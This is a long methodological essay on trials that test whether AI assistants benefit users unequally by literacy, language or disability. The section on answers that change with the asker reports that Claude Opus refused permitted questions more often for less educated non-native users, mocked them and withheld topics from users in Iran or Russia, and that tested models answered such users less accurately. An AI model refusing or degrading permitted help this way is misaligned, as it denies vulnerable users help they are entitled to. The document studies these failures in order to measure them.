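Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 within every group and arm, and the trial has N people. The average benefit is the difference between two means of N/2 people each, so its standard error is √(2/N + 2/N) = 2/√N. The difference in benefit between two equal-sized groups is calculated from four means of N/4 people each, so its standard error is √(4 × 4/N) = 4/√N.

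A trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.80 times its standard error at the usual 5 per cent significance level, or about 3.65 times at the 0.5 per cent level. If the standard error is 4/√N, an effect of 0.2 meets the 5 per cent requirement when 0.2 = 2.80 × 4/√N, which gives a sample size N of about 3,140.

| People needed to detect an effect of 0.2 | 5% level | 0.5% level |
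|---|---|---|
| Average benefit | 785 | 1,330 |
| Difference in benefit, equal groups | 3,140 | 5,330 |
| Difference in benefit, one group a tenth of the sample | 8,720 | 14,790 |

The last row uses a formula from *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (Cherlin, Bigirumurame and colleagues, 2023). If one group makes up a share r of the sample, the sample size needed is proportional to 1/(r(1 − r)), which is lowest when the groups are equal in size. The smallest of the four cells largely determines the precision (Ding, *Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). A trial that recruits drivers with limited English in proportion to their numbers may therefore waste most of its budget on fluent drivers.

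According to both Cherlin and colleagues and *Principles and Guidelines*, detecting a difference in benefit between groups usually takes four times as many people as detecting the average benefit. That holds only if the difference is as large as the average benefit, and the difference is often smaller. If an assistant gives one group a benefit of 0.3 and an equally large group a benefit of 0.2, the average benefit is 0.25 and the difference is 0.1. Detecting the average at the 5 per cent level takes about 500 people, while detecting the difference takes about 12,560, or 25 times as many.

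The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 110 people in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference in benefit between the groups is 0.38, and the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 is about 8 per cent. An estimate would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant, so a significant estimate would overstate that true difference nearly fourfold. A non-significant result from such a trial is no evidence that the groups benefit equally.

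Testing participants before assigning them to arms can reduce the number the trial needs. If the test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome in every group and arm, adjusting for them leaves 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent of the outcome variance, so the trial needs about 1,600 people instead of 3,140.

### Choosing the scale

Two groups' gains can rank differently depending on how researchers express them. If an assistant raises the success rate from 20 to 35 per cent in group A and from 80 to 90 per cent in group B, group A gains more in percentage points (15 against 10), but group B has the larger proportional drop in failures (50 per cent against about 19 per cent).

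| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 15 | 10 |
| Success rate with the assistant ÷ without it | 1.75 | 1.13 |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Share of failures avoided | 19% | 50% |

Standard regressions for yes-or-no outcomes use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A researcher who ran such a regression could report that group B gained more, while one who subtracted percentages would report from the same data that it gained less.

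Percentage points are better for deciding whom to help, because they show how many more people succeed. Per 1,000 users in each group, the assistant produces 150 more successes in group A and 100 more in group B. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) quotes STROBE, a reporting standard for observational studies, as describing a consensus in favour of this scale for public health and clinical decisions. But *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) gives theoretical reasons to expect effects in percentage points to vary more between groups than ratios or odds do. A ratio may therefore be a better guide to what would happen in a new population. Reporting all four success rates lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

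*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls a difference removable if it disappears on some other scale. If the assistant helps one group on average and harms the other, no change of scale can remove the difference, so this is the strongest kind of evidence that users need different treatment.

Ceiling effects cause a related problem. If fluent drivers already average 9.5 out of ten on a quiz, the assistant can raise their score by at most half a point, however much it teaches them. Drivers who start at five have ten times as much room to improve. Researchers might then conclude that the assistant mainly helps drivers with limited English, when harder questions might have shown equal gains. They can check for this in a pilot and include some questions that are hard for the strongest participants and others that the weakest can manage. If the outcome is a cancelled fine, though, the ceiling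 is a real limit on benefit, and the trial should show that drivers who would win 95 per cent of the time anyway have little to gain.

### False differences between subgroups

*Principles and Guidelines* calls for a test of the difference in benefit between groups, because testing each group separately can mislead. Researchers sometimes conclude from separate tests that the assistant works for one group but not the other. Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.25 for fluent drivers and 0.15 for the others, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the difference is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.14, so the trial gives little reason to think that the groups gain unequally.

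Testing many groups produces false positives just as testing many outcomes does, and the number of tests is the number of groups multiplied by the number of outcomes. The guidelines describe a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups. If these are 48 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 91 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here would require p < 0.001 and a much larger sample. Researchers can use a smaller sample if they name one or two traits beforehand and label everything else as exploration.

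### What the 2026 guidelines require

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles come from a standard framework for judging experiments and one from standards for open science.

| Principle | Question for the parking-fine trial |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure success with fines, or only how polished the letters are? |
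| Internal validity | Did the assistant cause the difference between the arms? |
| External validity | Which drivers, fines and assistants do the results apply to? |
| Statistical conclusion validity | How large is the effect, and how precise is the estimate? |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check the plan, the data and the analysis? |

Under the guidelines, researchers should register their plan in advance, including the main outcome and the subgroups, and measure AI literacy and subject expertise before randomising. In trials with fewer than 500 people, they should assign people in blocks within each group to keep the arms balanced. They should also report harms in both arms, such as loss of skill, even when the differences are not significant.

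The guidelines' strictest requirement is a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early mistakes in a young field set bad precedents. This threshold raises the number of people needed by about 70 per cent. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. A trial of 3,140 people has 1,570 in each arm but only 785 in each of the four cells, so whether it qualifies depends on whether "group" means an arm or a cell.

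There is also a template for stating results. Using it, the council might report that offering the assistant to drivers with limited English raised the share of their fines cancelled within three months by 6 percentage points, compared with leaving them to their usual sources. It would include a confidence interval and a warning about applying the result elsewhere. Anyone who can't specify the comparison or the population is probably claiming too much.

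The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research. It also rejects a lighter version for small teams, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. That is a fair point about what a trial can prove, but a small team could still learn something useful if it stated the gaps in its trial.

### When people use an assistant repeatedly

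A trial with one session measures only people's first encounter with the assistant. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with help from an algorithm. Every trial gave some people help more than once, but only 51 examined how the effect changes with repeated use or after the help ends.

They define four effects at a given time. Researchers can estimate all four in a two-session trial by randomly assigning people to have the assistant in both sessions, neither, only the first or only the second, and comparing second-session results. These invented figures show the percentage of correct answers in the second session.

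| | New to AI | Practised with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant in neither session | 40 | 50 |
| Assistant in the second session only | 38 | 60 |
| Assistant in both sessions | 50 | 60 |
| Assistant in the first session only | 43 | 46 |
| Immediate effect (second only − neither) | −2 | +10 |
| Habituation effect (both − second only) | +12 | 0 |
| Global effect (both − neither) | +10 | +10 |
| Skilling effect (first only − neither) | +3 | −4 |

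A single-session trial would have shown a benefit only for practised users, but after one session of practice both groups gain equally. The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A negative immediate effect followed by a positive habituation effect suggests that users need training or a simpler interface. The skilling effect measures what people can do once the assistant is removed.

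For longer trials, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge". Some people always have the assistant, some never do, some start at different times and others stop at different times. With five time points this makes ten schedules. For two sessions, their formula assigns about 31 per cent of people to never have the assistant, 25 per cent to always have it, 25 per cent to start in the second session and 18 per cent to stop after the first. The never-assisted group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it.

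A common alternative is to randomise each task, so that each person works with the assistant on some tasks and without it on others. This needs fewer people, but it can give a biased estimate. Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. Seeing its advice for the first time makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and long, constant use adds another 20. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points of accuracy, so constant use eventually raises accuracy by 24 points. If people have the tool for a random half of their tasks, they develop only half of the additional 20 points of reliance, and the measured gain is (10 + 10) × 0.8 = 16 points.

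The double wedge avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisier. In one set of simulations where people came to rely more on the tool, it had the smaller total error only with more than about 175 people when past use had a strong effect, and more than about 3,700 when the effect was weak. Comparing groups would require even more people. The method also assumes a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi say it therefore doesn't cover language models, which write free text and may adapt to the user, although the same concerns about changing behaviour apply.

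### Whether trials are too slow

Critics can reasonably object that by the time a trial with thousands of people finishes, nobody will still use the model it tested. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model, whereas a new trial needs new participants. Users change too, and another interviewee expected the same people to perform differently after six months of practice with AI.

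Some of the delay comes before and after the trial itself. The Oxford trial of medical advice finished recruiting 16 months before the paper came out. Researchers could publish a registered analysis within weeks of the last session, and shared sets of tasks would shorten preparation. Testing the tasks on AI agents first may reveal unclear instructions or loopholes, though it can't show how people will behave.

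Developers could save more time by using their own launches. Companies often release features in stages because they can't give them to everybody at once. If a company randomised the order of release within groups of users, those still waiting would serve as the control group. The trial would add little cost and would test the current model. The company would need to measure users' traits beforehand and follow their outcomes outside the app. The comparison ends when everyone has access, so this design works better for early outcomes than for late ones.

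A trial with a late outcome is usually the wrong tool for a decision about a model version that will be replaced in two months. Trials are more useful for questions that outlast a version, such as whether drivers who can't write a formal letter gain from good advice at all. A better model might write the letter for them, so researchers would need to repeat the trial. They can repeat it faster if they keep the same tasks, measures and pool of volunteers, and randomise people between the old model, the new one and the usual sources.

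## Testing with users who differ in literacy and language

In a trial that compares drivers with limited English to fluent drivers, one question about their English is a poor way to sort them into groups. A retired engineer who reads Polish easily but knows little English may struggle with a letter about a fine as much as a native English speaker who left school at 14, but the engineer needs a translation and the native speaker needs plainer words.

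### Measuring readers, languages and models separately

A user's reading skill, health or digital literacy, and command of the language can each limit how much an assistant helps them, and so can the model's quality in that language. Each of these has its own short test.

| What to measure | Short test | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading skill | Sentence comprehension part of the Wide Range Achievement Test | The person supplies missing words in short sentences |
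| Health literacy | S-TOFHLA | The person fills 36 gaps in health texts, in about seven minutes |
| Command of English | LexTALE | The person decides whether each of 60 strings of letters is an English word |
| The model's quality in a language | Belebele | The model answers the same questions about the same passages in 122 language varieties |

Health literacy is the ability to get and understand the information needed to make decisions about health. According to *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, 36 per cent of US adults have only basic or below-basic health literacy. On the S-TOFHLA, a health literacy test based on reading, scores up to 16 count as inadequate, 17 to 22 as marginal and higher ones as adequate. A low score may reflect poor reading rather than poor knowledge of health care. LexTALE, a vocabulary test for language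 learners, suits intermediate and advanced learners better than beginners. To measure digital literacy, researchers can watch people do two or three small tasks, such as attaching a photograph to a message.

Researchers should test the model separately from the users, because its answers may be worse in some languages no matter who asks. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports that three models, including GPT-4o from 2024, answered questions about grammar less accurately for languages with little digital presence. A general benchmark gives only a first indication, so researchers should also test the exact model used in the trial on the trial's own questions in each language and have bilingual experts grade the answers.

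Many studies ask people how well they read or cope, but people judge themselves against those around them, and some hide difficulties they are ashamed of. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) used a six-item questionnaire on health literacy. The answers were significantly related to how well people understood the letter among 341 adults from the general public, but not among 791 medical and nursing students. The students may have differed too little in literacy for any measure to predict their understanding, but a researcher relying on the questionnaire could not have known whether that was the reason.

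Years of schooling are a poor substitute too, since people forget skills and learn others after school.

### Answers that change with the person asking

Even a good model answering in the right language may give two people different answers to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B for this by putting a short user biography before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and SciQ, which supplied 1,000 science exam questions. The study compared each result with the same model's answers without a biography.

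On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The pattern was weaker on the science questions, where Claude Opus did significantly worse for less educated users but GPT-4's small drops in accuracy were not significant. Accuracy fell most when the biography described someone who was both less educated and a non-native speaker. Only one model refused more often.

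| Share of questions refused | No biography | Less educated, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74 per cent of those Claude Opus gave to less educated users. Some of these refusals imitated broken English. The model also refused to answer questions about subjects such as nuclear power and female health for less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered them for other users.

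The biographies were partly caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have much the same information about its user. The three models tested are now outdated, so the result doesn't show how current assistants behave, but it is a reason to test them.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar test with descriptions of people at three reading levels. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.8 per cent when the description suggested an advanced reader and 31.0 per cent when it suggested a beginner. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.2 and 51.1 per cent on the same questions, but on a set of very hard science questions it still scored 53.8 per cent for advanced readers and 48.5 per cent for beginners. The sample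 description of a beginner describes "a young student", so the test does not separate the effect of low literacy from that of being young.

The reading-level test covered only Claude models. The researchers also gave two 2025 models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, user descriptions that were either relevant to the question or irrelevant, such as an aspiring shipbroker for a question about medicine. With irrelevant descriptions, accuracy fell by 4.3 and 3.3 percentage points on the biomedical questions but changed little on general trivia. On short factual questions, standing instructions to answer objectively cut the effect of an irrelevant description on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 22 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

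Most users reveal their literacy through how they write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on requests written in English of varying skill. They had a language model produce these by translating real Chinese-language requests for help with writing. The instructions set a level from 1 to 4 for each of five qualities: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. Another model then scored the answers from 1 to 5, using a good translation of the request as its reference.

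Requests with vague content, weak organisation or a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses, but the models did not copy spelling mistakes. Each extra point for a request's content, organisation or vocabulary was associated with 0.04 to 0.14 more points for the answer. Making a model ten times larger was associated with about 0.21 more points.

Part of this gap may come from information missing from the requests. The instructions for the lowest level of content asked for vague ideas with very little grasp of the topic, so those requests probably lost information as well as polish. When a request gets a worse answer because it leaves out a fact, that is a failure in conversion, as with the patients who never said where the pain was. Spelling and punctuation had one of the two largest effects, which is better evidence that the models treat equivalent requests unequally.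 The scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of 0.55), and non-native speakers wrote none of the test prompts.

None of these tests measures how much the unequal answers harm users. Researchers could measure this by collecting the assistant's replies to drivers with limited English and to fluent drivers with the same problem, then giving other drivers with limited English a reply chosen at random from one set or the other. The difference in outcomes between the two groups is the first bracket of the equation for unequal benefit, the part due to the answers.

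### Adapting to the reader or leaving things out

The same matching shows up in ordinary use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a million conversations with Claude from November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each user's prompts and the replies. The average estimates for prompts and replies were strongly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states.

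This could be good adaptation, in which people who write plainly get plain replies. It could also mean that they are told less. Suppose a driver types "got fine sign hidden what do". One plain reply explains how to appeal and warns that appealing may forfeit the early-payment discount, while another leaves out the warning. Both might need six years of schooling to read, so a correlation between the reading levels of messages and replies cannot distinguish them.

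The correlation is also measured across places, and people in different places ask for different things. Appel and colleagues estimate that requests about software and the replies to them both take 13.8 years of schooling to read, while requests about everyday personal matters take 9.1 years and the replies 9.4. A region with many programmers would therefore score high for both requests and replies even if Claude never adjusted its replies to the user.

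A test of content would start with pairs of requests that give the same facts, one in plain English and one in formal English. Experts list the facts that a good answer needs, and graders count how many appear in each reply. Readers then answer questions about the reply, because they may not understand even a complete answer. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) describes a persistent trade-off in automatic simplification, where easier text often contains errors and omissions.

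Leaving facts out of an answer can help a weak reader and harm a strong one. If a full answer contains ten useful facts, a weak reader might take in four and a strong reader nine. A simplified answer that keeps seven of them might raise the weak reader's total to six but lower the strong reader's to seven. Which facts are left out matters more than how many, because a driver who understands six facts but never learns the deadline will lose the appeal.

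### Why readability formulas do not measure comprehension

Developers often check simplified text with a formula, because it costs nothing and needs no readers. The most common is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

"Appeal the fine before you pay it" has seven words and nine syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 9/7 − 15.59, or about 2.3. "Pay the fine before you appeal it" has the same words and grade but gives the opposite advice. The grade would also stay the same if the words were in random order. The formula doesn't measure whether the reader knows what an appeal is, whether the text explains the steps in a sensible order, or whether it is true.

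A readability formula can miss a gain in comprehension, as Bert and colleagues found when they studied hospital letters. GPT-4 rewrote an Italian discharge letter, and its score on an Italian readability index, where higher scores mean easier text, fell from 49.9 to 48.6. Yet the median reader from the general public scored 4 out of 5 on questions about the new letter and 2 on questions about the original. The new letter was better organised and explained terms, which the index does not measure.

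A readability formula is still useful for flagging text that may be too hard. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* reports that health organisations such as the American Medical Association recommend writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade reading level, so a leaflet that scores at grade 14 should be reviewed. But a score of grade 6 does not show that anyone with six years of schooling understood the leaflet.

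### Trials with human readers

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of simplified text, run by Google. The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to receive original texts, versions simplified by Gemini, or both. The 31 texts covered six areas, including biomedical research, law and finance, and participants answered two multiple-choice questions on each text, with five options per question.

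| Readers | Score with the original | Score with the simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues, all subjects | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Bert and colleagues, public without a health background (median) | 1 of 5 | 3.5 of 5 |
| Bert and colleagues, public with a health background (median) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Alarifi and colleagues, brain scan report (mean) | 5.61 of 7 | 5.78 of 7 |

In the Google trial, accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical texts but only 3.5 for legal ones. Questions that few people had answered correctly from the original text tended to improve most. This is weak evidence that people who find a text hard gain more from simplification, because a question can be hard even for strong readers. The researchers excluded people who neither spoke English natively nor used it as a primary language, so the trial could not show whether simplification helps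 people with limited English.

Bert and colleagues come closer to showing a difference in benefit. After adjustment for other traits, the rewritten letter raised comprehension by 1.67 points among people without a health background and by 0.46 among those who worked, had worked or were studying in health care. The difference of 1.21 points would mean that the rewritten letter removed much of the advantage of having a health background. But the two estimates come from separate models, which do not test the difference between them. The letter a participant received depended on whether their age was odd or even, about a quarter of participants did not finish the comprehension questions, and a health background reflects special knowledge more than reading skill. The rewritten letter did not significantly help anyone find the date of the follow-up appointment.

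Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly gave 803 people either an original brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model. They measured literacy with the S-TOFHLA. The gain from simplification was small, perhaps because more than four in five participants had a degree and most already understood the original well. The researchers compared the two arms and correlated literacy with other traits, but their analysis plan did not include the gain at each literacy level. Participants also took the literacy test after reading the report, though they should have taken it before.

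These trials support the claim that AI can make difficult text easier to understand. They do not establish that people with low literacy gain most, because none compared gains between groups with different literacy test scores. To make that comparison, researchers would need to recruit through places such as adult-education classes, since online panels reach few people who struggle to read a survey. They should also read the questions aloud, or they will mistake difficulty reading the questions for difficulty understanding the AI's answer.

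Asking people whether they understood is not a substitute for testing their comprehension. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, randomly assigned 1,000 South Korean adults to read original or simplified descriptions of health software. Self-rated understanding rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among those who read the simplified version and barely changed among those who read the original. The study included no factual questions, so its results can't show whether the simplified version improved actual understanding.

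### Speech, messages and translation

All these trials gave people something to read. An assistant that listens and speaks could help someone who reads poorly, and one that works in a local language could help someone who knows little English. Both can also fail in new ways. For example, speech recognition may make errors with some accents, and a listener can't glance back to check a deadline.

Researchers could test whether speech narrows the gap by randomly assigning people with low and with adequate reading scores to a spoken version of an assistant, a written version or their usual sources. They could then measure whether each person can say what to do and by when, and they should check the logs to see whether the system understood the request.

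Users can have trouble describing the help they need. In the diary study *Helping the Helper* (Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues, 2026), 27 people aged 60 to 87 contributed 57 written requests for help with phones and tablets. The researchers classed 24 as incomplete. One person wrote of a screen that "it's blown up so huge I can't move it". When a language model first clarified and rephrased the requests, automated solutions were correct 69 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the original wording. Human helpers also understood the rephrased requests better. The researchers chose participants for their age, so the result may not apply to people with little schooling, whose requests may fail for other reasons.

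Translation creates a harder problem because the people who need it most are least able to check it. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied whether users learn when to distrust a translation. Their 45 participants had basic, intermediate or fluent French. Each heard French sentences with a machine translation into English and could spend points to replace the translation of any sentence with a professional one. A separate program then used the resulting text to answer a question. Participants earned the most if the answer was right and they had replaced only the translations that needed it.

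Over 16 questions, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at picking out the bad sentences, but people with basic French did not. The basic speakers' points tended to fall because they ordered professional translations more and more often to be safe. Showing a transcript of the French helped people learn where the system went wrong. Highlighting likely errors raised accuracy, but people came to rely on the highlights.

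The groups were small, with 13 people in the basic one. The researchers had formed them partly by how participants rated translations, which makes it less surprising that the lowest group judged translations badly. Errors were also far more common than in normal use, with 11 of the 16 passages containing one that led to a wrong answer. Even so, the finding fits the Oxford trial, whose participants could hardly tell good suggestions from bad. A warning to check the translation does little for a driver who can't read the original. A trial should count how often such users act on a wrong translation as well as how often they succeed.

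### Who should set the level of an answer

If one reading level does not suit everybody, the assistant can guess the right one or the user can choose it. Guessing takes no effort from the user. The assistant can base its guess on harmless clues, such as the words in the question, but it can also use clues unrelated to how well the user would understand an answer.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked inside three small open models from 2024 for an estimate of the user's expertise. They subtracted the models' average internal activity for sentences by novices from that for sentences by experts to get a direction that represents expertise. Pushing a model's activity along this direction made its answers harder to read, so the models use something like an estimate of the user's expertise. They then added a remark such as "I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions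 about work. Gender, race and income all shifted the internal estimate somewhat. The reading level of the answers changed with income but barely with race or gender, and stating a relevant occupation generally shrank the differences.

The direction of the bias varied, and one model rated low-income users as more expert. The experiment measured reading level with formulas, so it shows that the wording changed but not whether any facts were lost. For larger models, *HALF* (2025) describes a simple test in which the evaluator gives a learner's gender and origin, asks the model to pick one of five explanations of the same topic, and checks whether the choice changes with the description.

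Misjudging a user's level can make a reply less effective even when the reply is accurate. In a trial reported in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), an assistant argued against people's mistaken beliefs about money. Its replies either matched people's self-rated financial sophistication or were pitched at least three levels above or below it. With matched replies, beliefs moved 54 points towards correction on a scale from −100 to 100. With replies pitched too low, they moved 29 points less, and people found the assistant less competent. Replies pitched too high did no worse than matched ones. But only people who rated their sophistication high enough could receive a reply three levels below their own, and an earlier study in the same paper had found that sophisticated people change their minds less, so part of the gap may come from differences in who was in each group.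 The trial also measured change in belief, and people can change their beliefs without following the argument.

Letting users choose how complex an answer is avoids the stereotypes, and people seem to like it. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly academics, a chatbot with a slider for five levels of complexity, and 13 of them valued the flexibility. To test the slider, the researchers had models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, answer 98 scientific questions at all five levels. They then checked whether jargon and the number of separate facts rose from each level to the next.

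Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, which rose at every step for 46 per cent of the questions. The number of facts rose at every step for 33 per cent. This is a strict test, since tossing a coin at each step would pass it only 6 per cent of the time, but a user who moves the slider still can't know how the content will change. A simpler setting may keep the facts or drop some, and a more advanced setting may contain fewer. The answers nearly always got longer, so they looked fuller. Aich, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language models in digital psychiatry*, found a similar fault in five older models, which produced inconsistent reading levels when asked for a set one and strayed from the topic.

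Letting users choose a setting has another weakness that better models would not fix. A driver who picks the simplest setting doesn't know the answer left out the warning about the discount, so has no reason to ask for more. People who are embarrassed about their reading may also avoid a setting labelled "simple".

It is probably better for the assistant to choose the content of an answer before its reading level. The assistant first identifies the facts the person needs to act, such as the deadline, the address and the risk of losing the discount, and keeps them in every version. It starts in plain language, and the user can ask for more detail, an explanation of a word or another language. The assistant then has little to guess about the person, and if it picks the wrong level, the user loses some reading time but doesn't miss a deadline. A trial could test whether weak readers end up better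 off by randomly assigning people to this design, an assistant that guesses the level or one with a slider. Graders would check the facts in each answer, and the drivers' appeals would be the outcome.

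## Testing with disabled users

A disability makes particular steps of using an assistant harder, and testers should identify which ones. Even when an answer is plain and includes every necessary fact, a blind user may not be able to find it with her screen reader, the program that reads the screen aloud. She may also be unable to follow an instruction to click a green button. If she photographs a road sign and the assistant misreads the hours on it, she may have no way to notice the mistake.

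### Where blind users lose the benefit

Screen reader users hear a page one item at a time, whereas sighted people can take it in at a glance. Kanchi, So and Gajos (2026), in *CORAL*, note that screen reader users often can't tell whether information they can't find is absent or inaccessible. They cite a 2026 survey that detected breaches of accessibility guidelines on the home pages of 95.9 per cent of the top million websites. An AI assistant's answer may therefore be correct and still send a blind user to a form she can't fill in.

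In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 14 blind people described getting help with computer problems from accessibility forums and from AI tools such as ChatGPT. The forums offered advice from people who had faced the same problem, but the advice was scattered, and listening to a thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes. AI tools replied directly, but they often referred to colours and screen positions even after users had said they were blind. They also described menus that didn't exist. A blind user has to search the interface item by item to rule out such a menu, which a sighted person can do quickly by looking.

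These interviews do not show which source helps more. To find out, researchers could randomly assign similar problems to a forum or an AI tool, then record how many problems people solve and how long they take, including time spent checking the answers.

Instructions for physical tasks are harder still. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) asked seven blind people to set up four household products using the manuals and their preferred AI tools. Most used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. It ran on GPT-4 during the study in mid-2025. The time limit was four times what six sighted people had needed with the manuals alone.

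| Task | Average share of steps correct without human help | Participants who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a desk organiser | 11% | 0 of 7 |
| Assemble a ring light | 48% | 1 of 7 |
| Set a lamp timer | 11% | 0 of 7 |
| Set an alarm clock | 0% | 0 of 7 |

The scoring was strict, since one mistake made every later step count as wrong, but the AI replies were also poor. About 80 per cent relied on colours, labels or figures even when participants asked for something they could feel, and 64 per cent contained false information. When the experimenter instead described each part by touch, gave one action at a time and explained how to check it by hand, participants needed nearly 80 per cent fewer clarifications. So better instructions would probably have helped, although a human helper can also adapt to what a participant is doing. Nobody tried the tasks without AI, so the study can't show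 whether the tools did more good than harm.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sighted by Default*, use "sighted-default bias" to mean that assistants describe a scene as if the listener could also see it. Their own assistant restates the user's goal to itself before answering, keeps replies short and admits uncertainty. Nine blind or low-vision people did navigation and object-finding tasks with it and with Doubao, a general-purpose assistant that also works over live video. Success rates were the same, but tasks took an average of 91.7 seconds with the new assistant and 116.7 with Doubao, a difference that measuring success alone would have missed.

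### High ratings and hidden errors

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind or low-vision people a GPT-4o app that described their photographs and answered questions about them. Participants used it for two weeks in late 2024 and rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76. Yet 22.2 per cent of the replies to answerable questions were partly or wholly wrong. For questions about text and graphics, the figure was 34.6 per cent, and the errors included wrong medicine doses and cooking times.

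Some of the satisfaction was deserved, because participants rated the whole exchange and 91.8 per cent of the initial descriptions contained no errors. But low ratings often came from people who had learned that an answer was wrong. One had received the wrong aeroplane seat number. Another had asked whether some cheese was mouldy, and a friend saw mould that the app had missed. Users who suspect a problem may also blame themselves. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants often attributed minor errors to their own camera work or lighting.

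Suppose an assistant gets one answer in five wrong, and users give one star to answers they know are wrong and five to all others. Users who notice every error give an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 stars. Users who notice half of the errors give 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The second group gives higher ratings even though its answers are just as bad and it acts on more of the wrong ones.

People with impaired sight also differ in how well they can check an AI's answers. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), every low-vision participant noticed recognition errors by comparing the app's markings with what they could see. A blind scientist interviewed for *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026) said they would need an accessible copy of the paper to check for invented numbers. Averaging results across blind and low-vision people would hide this difference.

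*Say It My Way* (2026) reports that some blind users compare answers from several apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel automated this comparison in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). They asked three models to describe each image three times, then summarised where the nine descriptions disagreed. With this method, their 15 participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description. The method can't expose an error that all the models make.

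Touch provides a more independent check. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes TouchingSpace, a map on a laptop trackpad that vibrates when a finger reaches a building. If the assistant places a theatre to the north-east, the user can feel for it there. Touch works best for checking claims about direction and distance, which were already the most reliable. In a test before the user study, the assistant answered at least 95 per cent of direction and distance questions correctly, compared with 83.0 per cent of all 393 questions.

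Preferences can also differ from measured results when nobody has been misled. He, McCracken and colleagues (2026), in *Touching or Chatting*, had 12 blind or low-vision people learn two advanced types of chart. Each person learned one type from text and a chatbot running GPT-5.2, and the other with a 3D-printed chart to touch as well. Eleven preferred having the printed chart, and the twelfth said it depended on the chart's complexity. But participants answered 30 per cent of questions about the chart type correctly with it and 32 per cent without it. Scores were identical on questions about their overall understanding of a new dataset. The researchers rated 50 per cent of participants' factual observations about that dataset as good with the printed chart and 44 per cent without it.

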